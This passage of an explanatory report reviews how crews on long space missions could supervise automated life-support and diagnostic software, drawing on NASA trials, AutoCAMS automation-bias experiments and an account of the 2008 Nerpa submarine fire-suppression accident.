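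The crews did every run with each of two sets of tools, for 20 runs in all. The first set resembled what station crews use today: voice communication, procedures in static documents, and alarms that go off when a single reading passes its limit. The second set added text messages and electronic procedures that let everyone see which step a crew member had reached. It also included a program called Advanced Caution and Warning, which diagnosed electrical faults and recommended what to do about them.

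After each run, participants rated their workload on a ten-point scale, where anything above 3 is unsatisfactory. The crews' average rose from 3.25 at the shorter delay to 4.1 at the longer one with today's tools, but fell slightly with the new tools. The flight controllers' workload seemed to rise with delay with either set of tools, partly because the new tools gave them more to watch. Crews completed only about one fewer activity on average at the longer delay, and the new tools made no clear difference to that drop.

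The participants' comments help explain the ratings. Crew members started other tasks while they waited for an answer, and then had to remember where they had stopped. One had to write down everything sent to Earth in case a request to repeat it arrived minutes later. Text messages helped because people could reread them. The diagnostic program let crews act sooner, and one participant reported finishing the recommended procedure before mission control confirmed it was correct. Nobody had formally given the crew more authority, but Earth's approval arrived too late to affect the decision.

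The crews always used the old tools first and then repeated the same combinations of delay and scenario with the new ones, so practice may explain some of the improvement. Practice doesn't easily explain why the new tools helped more at the longer delay. The crews also got all the new tools together, so the effect of the diagnostic program can't be separated from that of the others.

The small effect on completed activities is not very reassuring. Participants rated the simulation's realism at 3.1 out of 5, mainly because the habitat was much simpler than a real spacecraft. Frank and colleagues suggest that the crews had spare capacity and tried harder when the delay grew, which might not be possible in a real emergency. The published results also don't include error rates, so crews may have made more mistakes at the longer delay even though they finished almost as many tasks.

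The crews still depended on Earth for some things. Controllers gave them the settings for the water transfer and checked photographs of the exercise machine before anyone could use it. With the old tools, the crews also needed the controllers' deeper knowledge of the habitat to diagnose faults.

### Station crews and the water analyser

NASA next tried the idea in orbit. In *Demonstrating Autonomous Mission Operations Onboard the International Space Station*, Frank, Iverson and colleagues report a seven-month trial in which astronauts took over much of the work of managing a machine that tests their drinking water. The machine measures organic carbon, which indicates how clean the water is, and each test takes about three hours. Specialists on Earth normally schedule the tests, judge whether the machine is working properly and diagnose its faults. In the trial, the crew did this in 22 sessions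 with the help of new software. The software also monitored the station's laptops, but the crew made little use of that feature and the researchers had no reliable way to score it.

Two programs looked for problems in different ways. The first had learned to recognize normal operation from 46 earlier tests. It treated the sensor readings at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension per reading, and grouped the normal points into clusters. It reported an anomaly if the points from a new test were often unusually far from the nearest clusters.

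The second program had a model of the machine's parts and the ways each could fail. When the readings differed from the model's predictions, it searched for failures that would explain them. For example, if two pressure sensors gave abnormal readings, the cause could be an empty sample bag or a closed hose valve. The position of another valve might rule out the bag, leaving the hose valve as the likely cause.

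| Task | Judgements | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Crew, with the software: is the machine working normally? | 15 | 14 |
| Scheduling program: which activities are due? | 31 | 28 |
| First program: is there an anomaly? | 59 | 52 |
| Second program: is there a fault? | 59 | 59 |
| Second program: what is the fault, if any? | 59 | 57 |

These scores are less impressive than they look because the machine usually worked. Specialists judged only seven of the 59 tests abnormal. The first program caught five of those and raised five false alarms, so it was right 52 times, the same as a program that always answered "normal". The second program detected every fault, but there were only four, and it misdiagnosed two of them. The crew assessed 15 tests, four of them abnormal. It did better than always answering "normal", which would have been right 11 times, but it missed one of the abnormal tests, and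 that would be far too many for a machine that supplied oxygen.

Both misdiagnoses had causes that the model didn't include. In one case, a container of chemicals was faulty, which the developers had not anticipated. The software recommended checking for water leaks, and so did the crew, who may have relied too much on its advice or may have had no better information. In the other case, a failure elsewhere on the station had made the cabin hot, and the software diagnosed a fault in the machine's own chiller because it had no access to the cabin temperature. An AI with access only to a carbon dioxide scrubber's sensors could make the same mistake and have the crew take apart a working scrubber when the problem was its supply of cooling water.

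The software worked well on more familiar problems. When a crew member first used it to assess a test with a sample bag, the machine had stopped because the bag was underfilled. The astronaut found the cause, checked the bag, and told Earth the correct next step. The same problem had previously taken several rounds of questions, which could take hours on a mission to Mars.

People on Earth still did much of the work. The crew could request activities, but controllers scheduled them. Controllers and engineers set the limits for normal water quality, and staff sent the software an extract of the daily plan showing what was due. Problems in this process, such as a schedule that never reached the station, caused two of the three scheduling errors. The software ran up to six times slower in orbit than in ground tests, so it cut off some of its calculations until engineers on Earth changed the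 time limits.

The trial is good evidence that astronauts can manage a machine when they have the right information, but it covered a tiny part of the station. The water analyser gave the crew 22 readings to follow, while the whole station produces about 170,000. Frank and colleagues put the crew's time on the trial at no more than ten minutes a week.

### What 33 urgent incidents imply for a crew of four

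How much help a crew needs depends on how often something goes badly wrong. In *When Earth Is A Pale Blue Dot*, a 2025 presentation, Wu of NASA's Ames Research Center counts 33 incidents on the space station that needed urgent diagnosis, an average of 1.7 a year. The station has also had 660 alarms of the kind that call for immediate action, or 29 a year. Only some of the incidents and alarms concerned life support.

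At 1.7 incidents a year, the crew on the 879-day Mars mission described earlier should expect about four. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of none is *e*^(−4.1), or less than 2%. A Mars ship might have fewer incidents than the station because it would have less equipment. But the station had about twice as many incidents a year when it was new, and a Mars ship would be new for its whole mission.

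Wu reports that more than 85 specialists, with about 660 years of console experience in total, are available to help with such incidents. Four astronauts with the same average experience, nearly eight years each, would have about 5% of that total, and each would have to cover five or six of the 22 specialities. Training can't close this gap. Station crews train for about ten months for each month in space. At that ratio, a crew would need 24 years to prepare for the Mars mission, but flight operations experts think NASA should plan for two years at most.

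A larger crew would bring more expertise. Parisi and colleagues note that submarines and Antarctic expeditions, which also face long isolation, tend to have large, experienced crews and plenty of spare parts. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun used Antarctic exploration as a model when he proposed sending at least 70 people to Mars. But each extra person needs air, water and food, so NASA is looking for ways to put more of the expertise into software.

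### Daphne-AT

Researchers at Texas A&M University are developing Daphne-AT, a virtual assistant to help astronauts deal with faults when they can't reach Earth. According to Starlust's *AI assistant may help astronauts solve emergencies in space*, it continuously checks data from the spacecraft, including oxygen and carbon dioxide levels. When a reading leaves its normal range, Daphne-AT alerts the crew, suggests possible causes and presents established procedures for fixing the problem. If carbon dioxide were rising, for example, it might suggest a failed scrubber and show the steps for starting the spare. The astronauts decide what to do, which puts Daphne-AT at about level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

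The researchers first tested Daphne-AT with graduate students in a virtual-reality version of HERA, a ground habitat where NASA studies isolated crews. The students resolved faults significantly faster with the assistant, and their mental workload was lower. Their awareness of the situation stayed about the same.

The researchers then tested Daphne-AT in HERA itself, with eight crews of four who each lived there for 45 days. The crew members were engineers, pilots and other professionals, and the assistant made no significant difference to how quickly they resolved faults. Daniel Selva, who leads the project, attributes this partly to their greater training and experience. They also had more time with the assistant and more chances to solve different faults, which were drawn from a limited set.

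The HERA result deserves more weight because those participants were more like astronauts. It doesn't show that Daphne-AT would be useless on a real mission, since people who have practised a fault many times need little advice about it. A fault the crew had never seen would be a better test. But Daphne-AT offers established procedures, and Parisi and colleagues point out that no single procedure will resolve the unexpected failures that worry them most. In those cases the assistant's suggested causes would be more useful than its procedures, and the results Starlust reports don't include how often those suggestions were right.

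### How much authority the software should have

Frank (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a small crew cannot take over everything mission control does, so the vehicle has to do more. One NASA demonstration on the station shows how this can work while a person still decides whether to begin. An astronaut started up a rack of experiment equipment with a single action, and the software then issued 59 commands and monitored 236 readings, work that normally takes three flight controllers.

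This argument is harder to extend from routine work to emergencies. A crew may lack the expertise to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, but the software may lack it too. The program that diagnosed the water analyser failed on exactly the faults that its developers had left out. A language model could suggest causes that nobody had listed in advance, but it could also suggest a convincing but wrong one, and four busy astronauts might struggle to tell the difference.

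In *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)*, a report for the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, Valinia, Allen and colleagues (2022) treat onboard systems that combine sensor readings with engineering data as a critical need. In a summary of the report, Wu also warns that automation can make people's tasks harder, especially in abnormal situations, if designers have not considered how people and machines will work together.

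Wang (2025), in *Space AI*, argues that long delays and urgent decisions make purely manual control inadequate for many future missions, but that accountability and the ethics of delegating high-stakes decisions to machines remain unresolved. For life support, someone therefore has to decide before launch who is accountable for decisions the software makes while the crew is asleep.

For *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, Anderson (2026) sent a survey to a specialised group of 123 people and received 25 replies, mostly from people with experience as astronauts or in simulated missions. None favoured fully autonomous decision-making. They preferred an AI assistant under human supervision and considered it essential that an override always be available. They would accept only minimal risk from AI in life support and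 navigation, but more in scientific experiments.

If the 25 were a random sample of a large group, up to about 11% of the whole group could support the idea even though none of the 25 did, at 95% confidence. But they volunteered, so people with strong views on AI may be overrepresented. The survey is useful evidence of what crews would accept, but it can't show which arrangement would keep them safest.

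A crew that wants to supervise its AI rather than give it full autonomy could still want automatic action in narrow cases. The station's software, for example, already stops fans and closes vents in an emergency without waiting for approval. On the way to Mars, an always-available override would have to be on board, because a command from Earth could take 22 minutes to arrive.

All respondents to Anderson's survey wanted to help develop and train the AI they would use. Their involvement could make the crew safer as well as more comfortable with the system. An astronaut who had helped build the water analyser's software might have known that it had no access to the cabin temperature, and checked the temperature before blaming the chiller.

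## Laboratory experiments on operators of an automated cabin-air system

Most of the people Anderson surveyed considered an override essential, but an override only helps a crew that can notice when the software is wrong and run the equipment without it. Psychologists have tested both abilities with the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS, initials also used for an air monitor on submarines), a simulation of spacecraft life support that Hockey, Wastell and Sauer built in the 1990s. Its developers wrote an automated version for the European Space Agency to study performance and mental stress in a closed cabin, according to *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*. Researchers in Berlin later produced AutoCAMS 2.0, which includes an assistant that diagnoses faults.

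### What the participants do

AutoCAMS 2.0 simulates five automatic systems, which normally keep oxygen, nitrogen (and so cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges. Nine faults can occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen supply. For example, a valve may be blocked, leaking or stuck open, or a sensor may be defective.

When a fault occurs, a warning light comes on and a clock starts. The participant has to work out the cause and choose a repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, while the participant controls the affected gas by hand. If the repair was wrong, the light stays red and the manual work continues.

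The tank levels, flow rates and graphs are hidden until the participant clicks on them, and then they appear for only ten seconds. This lets the researchers record which evidence each participant looked at before making a decision. Two to four readings are enough to identify most faults, but for the hardest ones the participant also has to operate a control and see how the system responds. Each participant also has to write down the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears. The researchers use these two tasks to measure how much attention the participant has to spare.

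### Aids that diagnose and aids that act

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three versions of the assistant. The first only named the fault. The second also listed the steps for dealing with it. The third carried out all the steps itself once the participant approved, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

The participants were 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. After a day of training, they worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks. In the middle three blocks, one group continued by hand and each of the other groups used one version of the assistant.

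At the end of the fourth block, after 18 correct diagnoses, the assistant misdiagnosed an extra fault. The researchers had told participants that the assistant was not perfectly reliable and that they should check its diagnoses.

| What the assistant did | Average time to identify a fault | Average time oxygen was out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the fault | 28.3 s | 143 s | 6 of 14 |
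| Named the fault and listed the actions | 28.5 s | 138 s | 7 of 14 |
| Named the fault, listed the actions and carried them out on approval | 20.9 s | 103 s | 5 of 14 |

While the assistant was right, students who had it chose the correct repair first time for nearly 100% of faults, compared with 91% for those working by hand. The third version kept oxygen in range best, as expected, because it did the controlling. Its users also identified faults faster, even though all three versions gave the same diagnoses. They seem to have accepted the diagnoses with less checking, and on the hardest faults they tended to skip the part of the check that involved operating a control.

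When the assistant was wrong, 18 of the 42 students who used it followed its advice. Only one of the 14 students working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. If the assistant had made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. The differences between the three versions of the assistant were not statistically significant, but groups of 14 are too small to show that the versions were equally risky.

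Psychologists call this kind of mistake automation bias. Of the 18 students who made it, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong, and only seven had stopped checking. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it moved on at their normal pace. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing".

### When an imperfect aid is still worth having

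These numbers give a rough idea of how accurate an assistant has to be. Suppose it is wrong for a fraction *e* of faults. Its users make almost no mistakes when it is right, and follow it 43% of the time when it is wrong, so they get about 0.43*e* of all faults wrong. People working by hand get about 9% wrong. The assistant therefore reduces errors when

0.43·e < 0.09

which means when *e* is below about 21%. An assistant that was wrong once in 100 faults would lead its users to misdiagnose about 0.4% of them, far fewer than they would by hand.

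Over-reliance is therefore a better argument against counting on the crew to catch the assistant's mistakes than against using a good assistant. The users caught 57% of the mistakes, compared with the 80% assumed in the worked example on NASA's override rule. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally harmful. An assistant's errors may be concentrated in unfamiliar faults, as they were with the space station's water analyser, and the crew would find those hardest to check.

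The 43% figure also varies widely between experiments. In two earlier ones by members of the same group, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. If 75% did so, the assistant would be worth having only if it were wrong for fewer than 12% of faults.

### How one early failure changed people's behaviour

Manzey and colleagues then gave 88 other students the version that acts on approval. For half of them, the first diagnosis of the session was wrong. The assistant was then right five or 20 times in a row before it gave everyone a wrong diagnosis.

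Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the assistant fail before followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. In the longer sessions, students who had seen a failure opened 97% of the readings they needed to check the correct diagnoses, compared with 92% for the others. Seeing a failure sharply reduced students' trust in the assistant, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they kept checking carefully as it did. This is encouraging for training, although the whole session lasted only about two hours and the effect might fade over months.

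The experiment also tested whether people can look at a reading without taking it in. As soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been. Of the eleven students who accepted it, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly recall what they had seen, and three of those said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the assistant and followed it anyway. Of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis, all but four recalled everything they had checked.

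### Loss of manual skill

The researchers removed the assistant for the last block of the first experiment and compared each group's performance with its own first block. All the groups diagnosed faults at least as well as before. Students whose assistant had left the actions to them also kept oxygen in range better than before, while those whose assistant had acted for them did this slightly worse.

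The effect was fairly weak and only just statistically significant, but it appeared after two hours with the assistant. It was specific to the work the assistant had taken over. The students had kept reading the evidence, so they kept getting better at diagnosis, but they had stopped operating the valves. This suggests that a habitat crew that reviews an AI's diagnoses every day would still get little practice at running the scrubber.

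An earlier experiment by Lorenz and others seems to contradict this. Its most automated assistant acted after a fixed delay unless the participant vetoed the action, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. When the automation failed completely, participants who had used this assistant coped better than those who had received only advice. They had also spent more time checking the diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues point out that the fixed delay meant participants gained nothing by approving quickly, whereas participants in their own study could finish sooner by clicking at once. They also caution that practice effects make the earlier result hard to interpret. The comparison still suggests that it is a bad idea to let operators finish sooner by approving quickly.

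### Tired operators

The Berlin group also tested people who had gone without sleep. Thirty-two students worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Half had an assistant that only diagnosed faults, and half had one that also acted when the student approved. The assistant gave its only wrong diagnosis in the second session, which was at night for half the students.

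Tiredness made students more careful. Seven of the 16 students given the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 given it at night. At night, students also spent longer checking a diagnosis (an average of 22.7 seconds, compared with 19.6 during the day) and opened more of the readings they needed. They apparently knew they were impaired and tried to compensate. This took more effort, and they responded more slowly to the icon.

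At night, the assistant that acted was more helpful than the other one, and its users diagnosed faults as quickly as they did during the day. But they had much more trouble returning to manual control at night than during the day, while the students with the other assistant did not. A crew might therefore get through an exhausting week with an AI running the plant, then be least able to take over if it failed at the end. The experiment also covered only one bad night. People can make a special effort for a few hours, but a crew that slept badly for months might not be able to sustain it.

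### Who should choose the level of automation

Dorais and colleagues thought either a person or the software might change the level of autonomy. Sauer later compared these arrangements in experiments with versions of the cabin-air task, using loud noise to cause stress.

In one experiment with 36 participants, either the participants chose the level of automation, events in the simulation changed it, or the software changed it in response to their performance. None of the three schemes clearly produced the best results. People who chose for themselves managed the system more actively and felt more confident, while those whose level depended on their performance reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety. In another experiment, each of 60 people could choose freely, received prompts to choose, or had to choose. All three approaches reduced the harm from noise, partly because people picked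 higher levels of automation when it was loud. Requiring a choice worked marginally better than the other two.

People who can choose their level of automation don't change it often. *How operators make use of wide-choice adaptable automation* (2017) pools five experiments in which 154 participants could choose from up to six levels. About 95% clearly preferred one level. In an experiment with 40 participants, most settled on a level that relieved them of most of the work but left the decisions to them. An astronaut with the same habits would probably approve the AI's proposals for the whole mission and rarely operate a valve.

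Work on other tasks gives no clear answer about who should choose the level of automation. In *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2019), people looked and listened for targets, and did better at a level the researchers had fixed than when they chose from four themselves. Those who were better at controlling their attention preferred less automation. In *Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production*, Berretta, Tausch and Glogowski (2025) compared letting the system choose with letting the worker choose in manufacturing. Judging by their title, they favour the system only tentatively.

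In life support, task performance alone probably shouldn't determine whether the crew or the software sets the level of automation. Software that sets the level also decides how much authority the crew has, and an error that makes it misjudge the cabin could also make it choose the wrong level. The crew should be able to lower the level at any time, even if the software normally sets it.

### Eighteen experiments and a dispute over nuclear crews

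The same trade-off appears well beyond cabin air. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a meta-analysis that three of them published with a fourth researcher in 2014. It combined 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a given stage of the work or takes on later stages, such as choosing and carrying out actions.

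The meta-analysis ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result. It then measured how well the two rankings agreed, on a scale from +1 (the result rises with every increase in automation) to −1 (the result falls with every increase).

| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
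| Manual performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of what the system is doing | 11 | −0.29 |

The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. They found that the trade-off was steepest when automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. Across six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation with manual performance after a failure was −0.90. But only two of the six seem to have measured such performance, and both were the AutoCAMS experiments described above. In the larger one, an assistant that listed the right actions harmed manual skill only when it also carried them out. The evidence is therefore stronger that people lose skills they don't use than that the harm begins when automation chooses actions.

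Jamieson and Skraaning, two researchers in the nuclear field, doubt that any of this applies to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question whether scales of automation can predict performance in complex work. They then tested the idea with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale control room simulator. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports that the crews were more aware of the situation when more was automated, and no worse at handling failures.

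Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the failure of a valve in the plant, not of the automation, which guided the crews through test procedures and worked throughout. They also object that awareness was measured by asking which readings were important, not what the readings were, and that eight crews in each condition may have been too few. The operators did rate themselves as more out of touch at higher degrees of automation. But Wickens and colleagues concede that the 2014 analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces, and that the question remains open.

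The first of these objections is right, but it also shows why the nuclear result matters to a habitat. Machines often break, as NASA's water recovery test showed, and automation that keeps working and helps trained people deal with a broken valve is a large benefit. The lumberjack effect doesn't contradict this, because it concerns failures of the controller itself, which the nuclear experiment didn't test.

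Newer evidence from simulated air traffic control is consistent with the 2014 analysis. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) had people detect and prevent conflicts between aircraft. When the automation failed to resolve a conflict, participants who had been using the less automated system stepped in faster.

### Students and astronauts

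Most of the AutoCAMS evidence comes from students who worked for a few hours in no danger. Astronauts train for years and would know that a wrong repair could kill them, so they might well check more carefully. The sleep-deprived students became more careful when they had reason to doubt themselves, and fear of suffocating might have a similar effect.

Expertise does not seem to be enough protection, though. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites studies that found both experts and novices were complacent, meaning they monitored an automated system too little. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment in which pilots used aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft. When the aids were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that the advice was wrong. Their performance suffered more when the aid recommended an action than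 when it only identified where the ice was.

The sessions were short, so the results are probably better than they would be on a long mission. A student in the first experiment dealt with 31 faults in less than three and a half hours. At the space station's average of 1.7 urgent incidents a year, a crew would take about 18 years to see as many. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that people whose systems fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Manzey and colleagues also say that their experiments may understate the loss of manual skill, because such loss normally takes months or years.

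The exact percentages therefore shouldn't be applied to astronauts. The general pattern is more believable, because each part of it also appears in other tasks, and the tendency to follow bad advice also appears in professionals. Nobody yet knows how a trained crew would behave after a year with an almost faultless AI, and laboratory experiments lasting a few hours can't settle it.

### Practice, readings and checks before approval

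A crew that never operates the plant may lack the skill to use its override. It would also need the most skill when it took over, because something would already have gone wrong and the usual settings might no longer work.

Regular manual operation is the most direct remedy for complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* mentions returning control to the operator from time to time as a well-established way to prevent it. In a habitat, carbon dioxide builds up slowly enough that an astronaut could practise running the real scrubber while the AI kept monitoring. Pressure control leaves much less time to correct a mistake, so the crew should practise it in a simulator. Practice has to be scheduled, since the AutoCAMS participants rarely changed automation levels when the choice was theirs.

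Training should also include wrong diagnoses. A single early wrong diagnosis cut the share of students who followed a later one from 20% to 5%. In Sauer's experiment with 40 participants, however, some trained with automation that was right only half the time, and this made little difference to how they behaved afterwards. One possible reason is that people treat automation that bad as broken, while a rare mistake by a good assistant teaches them to check. Crews could practise with a copy of the AI that occasionally misdiagnoses a simulated fault, so nobody has to plant false advice in the system that controls their air.

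People may still check less after training ends. Participants classified ships' movements with a machine-learning aid. Once they were no longer required to gather evidence or use the aid, they did less of both, though they still performed better than without the aid.

The crew also needs to see the raw readings, but displaying them is not enough, since 11 students opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis. A better check would make the person use the reading. Before approving a repair to the nitrogen supply, for example, an astronaut might have to enter the measured flow and say whether it fitted the diagnosis. The three students who remembered a normal flow might then have noticed that it was low. Designers would need to test this, because people can learn to copy numbers without thinking. For the most serious actions, a second astronaut could diagnose the fault before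 seeing the AI's answer, which would be closer to the conditions in which 13 of 14 students got it right.

The crew has time for such checks before switching scrubbers, so there is little reason to reward fast approval of a switch. A fast leak leaves no time for a check, so the automatic response has to be safe without one.

These checks matter more when an AI adviser is built on a language model, because it can give a fluent explanation for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency is more likely when an aid gives no explanation, so explanations may help, but only if the crew can compare them with something the adviser did not write. Trials of such advisers should therefore measure how quickly crews resolve faults, the main result reported for Daphne-AT, and also include wrong advice and a period without the adviser, as the AutoCAMS experiments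 did.

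## The fire-suppression gas release aboard the submarine Nerpa

On 8 November 2008, the fire-suppression system aboard the nuclear submarine Nerpa released gas into sealed compartments and killed 20 people, although there was no fire. Russian prosecutors alleged that a sailor had set off the system by using a control panel carelessly. Two juries acquitted the sailor, and no court established the cause.

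### Who was aboard

The Nerpa was on sea trials in the Sea of Japan and had not yet joined the navy. The Amur shipyard had started building it in 1991, stopped when the money ran out, and finished it years later. The Christian Science Monitor's *Russian sub accident points to Navy's shortcomings* gives the navy's count of 208 people aboard, 81 of them servicemen. The other 127 were civilians, mostly shipyard workers and engineers. Digges (2008), reporting for the environmental group Bellona, gives the normal crew as 73.

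The submarine had at most 81 trained crew, and probably fewer. Alexander Nikitin, a former submarine captain whose analysis Bellona (2008) published, described the naval crew as young and inexperienced. Valery Koroliuk, a retired submariner, writes in *Nerpa vs Chakra* (2011) that the navy's commander-in-chief had ordered the crew's training to end early. His claims need some caution because he also speculates there about a plot against India, which was due to lease the submarine. Prosecutors later accused the submarine's commander of failing to train the crew on the new equipment.

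Seventeen of the civilians aboard (13%) and three of the servicemen (4%) died. Location may explain the difference as much as training does. Nikitin explains that a submarine on trials has too few bunks, so many of the extra people rest in the bow. The dead included the head of the submarine's chemical service and the shipyard engineer in charge of the tests, who presumably knew the vessel well.

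### How the gas floods a compartment

Russian submarines carry a fire-suppression system called LOKh, a Russian abbreviation for "submarine volumetric chemical". Each compartment has a LOKh station that can send Freon 114B-2 into that compartment or a neighbouring one. The Freon evaporates and interrupts the reactions that keep a fire burning. The compartment has to be sealed to keep the vapour concentrated, which also makes it hard for the people inside to leave. Nikitin says that anyone without a breathing set is poisoned within two or three minutes and that the process can't be stopped quickly once it starts.

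The quantity of gas suggests that poisoning mattered more than lack of oxygen, although news reports mostly describe the victims as suffocated. Altair's *Marynarz winien awarii na Nerpie?* (2008), a Polish defence news report, reports that 120 kg of the gas entered the compartment where people died. At 260 grams per mole, that is about 460 moles, or 11½ cubic metres of vapour. Even in a compartment of only 200 cubic metres, evenly mixed vapour would lower the oxygen from 21% to about 19.8%, which is easily breathable. However, the vapour is about nine times as dense as air, so it could have collected around people lying near the deck.

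If that figure is roughly right, an oxygen sensor would have given a nearly normal reading while people were dying. Any controller, AI or otherwise, that manages air in a space with this kind of fire-suppression system therefore needs a sensor that detects the suppression chemical.

### Who could start it, and from where

The submarine had a central control panel and local panels that could perform the same functions for their own sections. According to Altair's sources, who were close to the military prosecutors, the sailor Dmitry Grobov was on watch at a local panel and changed a temperature reading from the true 30 °C to 78 °C. The computer prompted him to confirm that the fire system was needed, and he did. An access code should have kept unauthorised people from using the panel, but during the trials somebody had written the codes on the panels in pencil.

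Experts disagreed about whether the system could release gas without a person. Dmitri Romanov, a former deputy chief designer at the Rubin submarine design bureau, told the press that a sailor always has to confirm a release, and can do so from a local panel only if the panel has lost contact with the central post. But a former submarine captain quoted in The Moscow Times' *Poor Preparation Blamed for Deaths on Sub* said that newer submarines have systems that switch on automatically. Koroliuk writes that the Nerpa was the first of its class with an automated system, and that its software could release gas without authorisation from the central post. Romanov may have been describing older systems.

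If Romanov's rule did apply to the Nerpa, the prosecution's account is incomplete. A local panel still connected to the central post should have rejected Grobov's confirmation. Even if he pressed the buttons, either the connection had failed or the software did not enforce the rule.

### What people heard and why they could not breathe

Survivors disagreed about whether the alarm came before the gas. One shipyard worker said the siren sounded and gas came in immediately. Digges (2009) cites two others, Sergei Anshakov and a sailor, Denis Kashevarov, who said the alarm came only after the gas. Anshakov then heard a duty officer order everyone over the intercom to put on breathing sets. Kashevarov described a second wave of gas, after which he passed out. In all three accounts, nobody in the compartment had useful warning.

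The gas was released at about 8:30 in the evening, when some people were asleep directly under the stream. Others panicked or could not reach a breathing set. Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet, suggested there might not have been enough sets, while a member of the investigating commission said there was one for everybody. Even if there were enough, sets in a locker or another compartment would have been little use. A retired captain said civilians on trials often walk around a submarine without their sets, as if they were in their factory.

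Koroliuk explains that the user of a breathing set must first breathe out into the mask to start regenerating the air, which inexperienced people may have forgotten or been unable to do. He also repeats a claim that half the masks did not work. Nobody seems to have published an inspection of the masks that would show how many were faulty and how many had been used wrongly.

The crew surfaced the submarine, opened the hatches and ventilated the compartments. They brought 40 people up on deck and worked for ten hours in protective breathing gear to get the vessel home. Koroliuk says that investigators faulted the commander, Dmitry Lavrentyev, for ventilating because it broke damage control instructions written for submarines without automated fire systems. He thinks the ventilation prevented at least fifty more deaths. That number is a guess, but the people inside clearly needed clean air,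 and an automated controller that strictly enforced the old instructions would have kept the hatches shut.

### What set it off

Of the rival explanations, a sailor's action or a control fault could explain why the gas was released. The wrong chemical or a lack of usable breathing sets could explain why so many people died, but not what started the release.

The case against Grobov rested largely on a reported confession and the submarine's data recorder. Colleagues feared that investigators had pressured him into confessing, and he pleaded not guilty in court. An anonymous source told the newspaper Kommersant that the recorder showed a sudden, sharp rise in temperature, after which the fire system "reacted as programmed". This fits the allegation, but a faulty sensor or a software error could produce the same record. Investigators would have needed a log of panel entries to distinguish between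 these explanations.

Even people who thought Grobov had released the gas disagreed about why. Prosecutors said he was bored. Some press reports said he believed the panel was disconnected, and former submariners thought he had probably made a mistake while following an officer's orders.

There is also reasonable evidence for a control fault. Two days after the accident, before investigators accused anyone, a shipyard engineer said the fire system had gone off without cause that summer. Altair's *Nerpa* (2008) reports that engineers from the acceptance team had dealt with the problem. Koroliuk quotes a Russian newspaper report of another false activation after the accident, while the submarine was in the shipyard. A failure of the central computer might also explain the late warning. But an official on the investigating panel said the system had been in working order. Given the earlier misfire,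 that is hard to accept without a detailed account of what went wrong in the summer and how the engineers fixed it.

### What was in the tanks

Several sources say the tanks held something other than pure Freon. TASS reports that the victims inhaled Freon and tetrachloroethylene, a solvent used for dry cleaning and removing grease. Koroliuk thinks the tanks may have contained only the solvent. Lavrentyev's lawyer accused officials of buying a cheap poison instead of the proper chemical and said investigators didn't want to find out why. In May 2011, shipyard workers made a similar claim in an open letter defending the two men.

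The wrong chemical may have made the release deadlier, but according to Nikitin, even pure Freon, the correct chemical, would have left anyone who slept through the alarm with only a few minutes. The dose may also have been too high. Koroliuk says three stations fed one compartment, while Altair reports that only two released gas and a third did not operate. Without published measurements of the gas and the victims' exposure, no one can say how many people would have survived a single dose of the correct chemical.

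### Two acquittals

Prosecutors charged Grobov with causing death by negligence and Lavrentyev with abuse of authority that led to deaths. Grobov faced up to five years in prison and Lavrentyev up to ten. The navy meanwhile left Lavrentyev in command of the Nerpa, which suggests it did not share the prosecutors' view of him.

The first trial was closed to the public and lasted four months. In September 2011, TASS reported that the jury had acquitted both men. The jurors found that investigators had not proved that human action directly caused the release. In May 2012, the military board of Russia's Supreme Court overturned the acquittal and ordered a retrial.

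A second jury unanimously acquitted both men on 26 April 2013. According to RIA Novosti's *Jury Clears Two Men in Nerpa Submarine Disaster Retrial* (2013), an admiral had claimed that week that investigators were hiding a video that cleared the crew, and officials denied that it existed. Prosecutors appealed again in May (Sputnik International, 2013). That appeal seems to have failed, because PrimaMedia's later retrospective, *Трагедия без виновных* ("Tragedy without culprits"), says the case ended in acquittal and nobody was punished.

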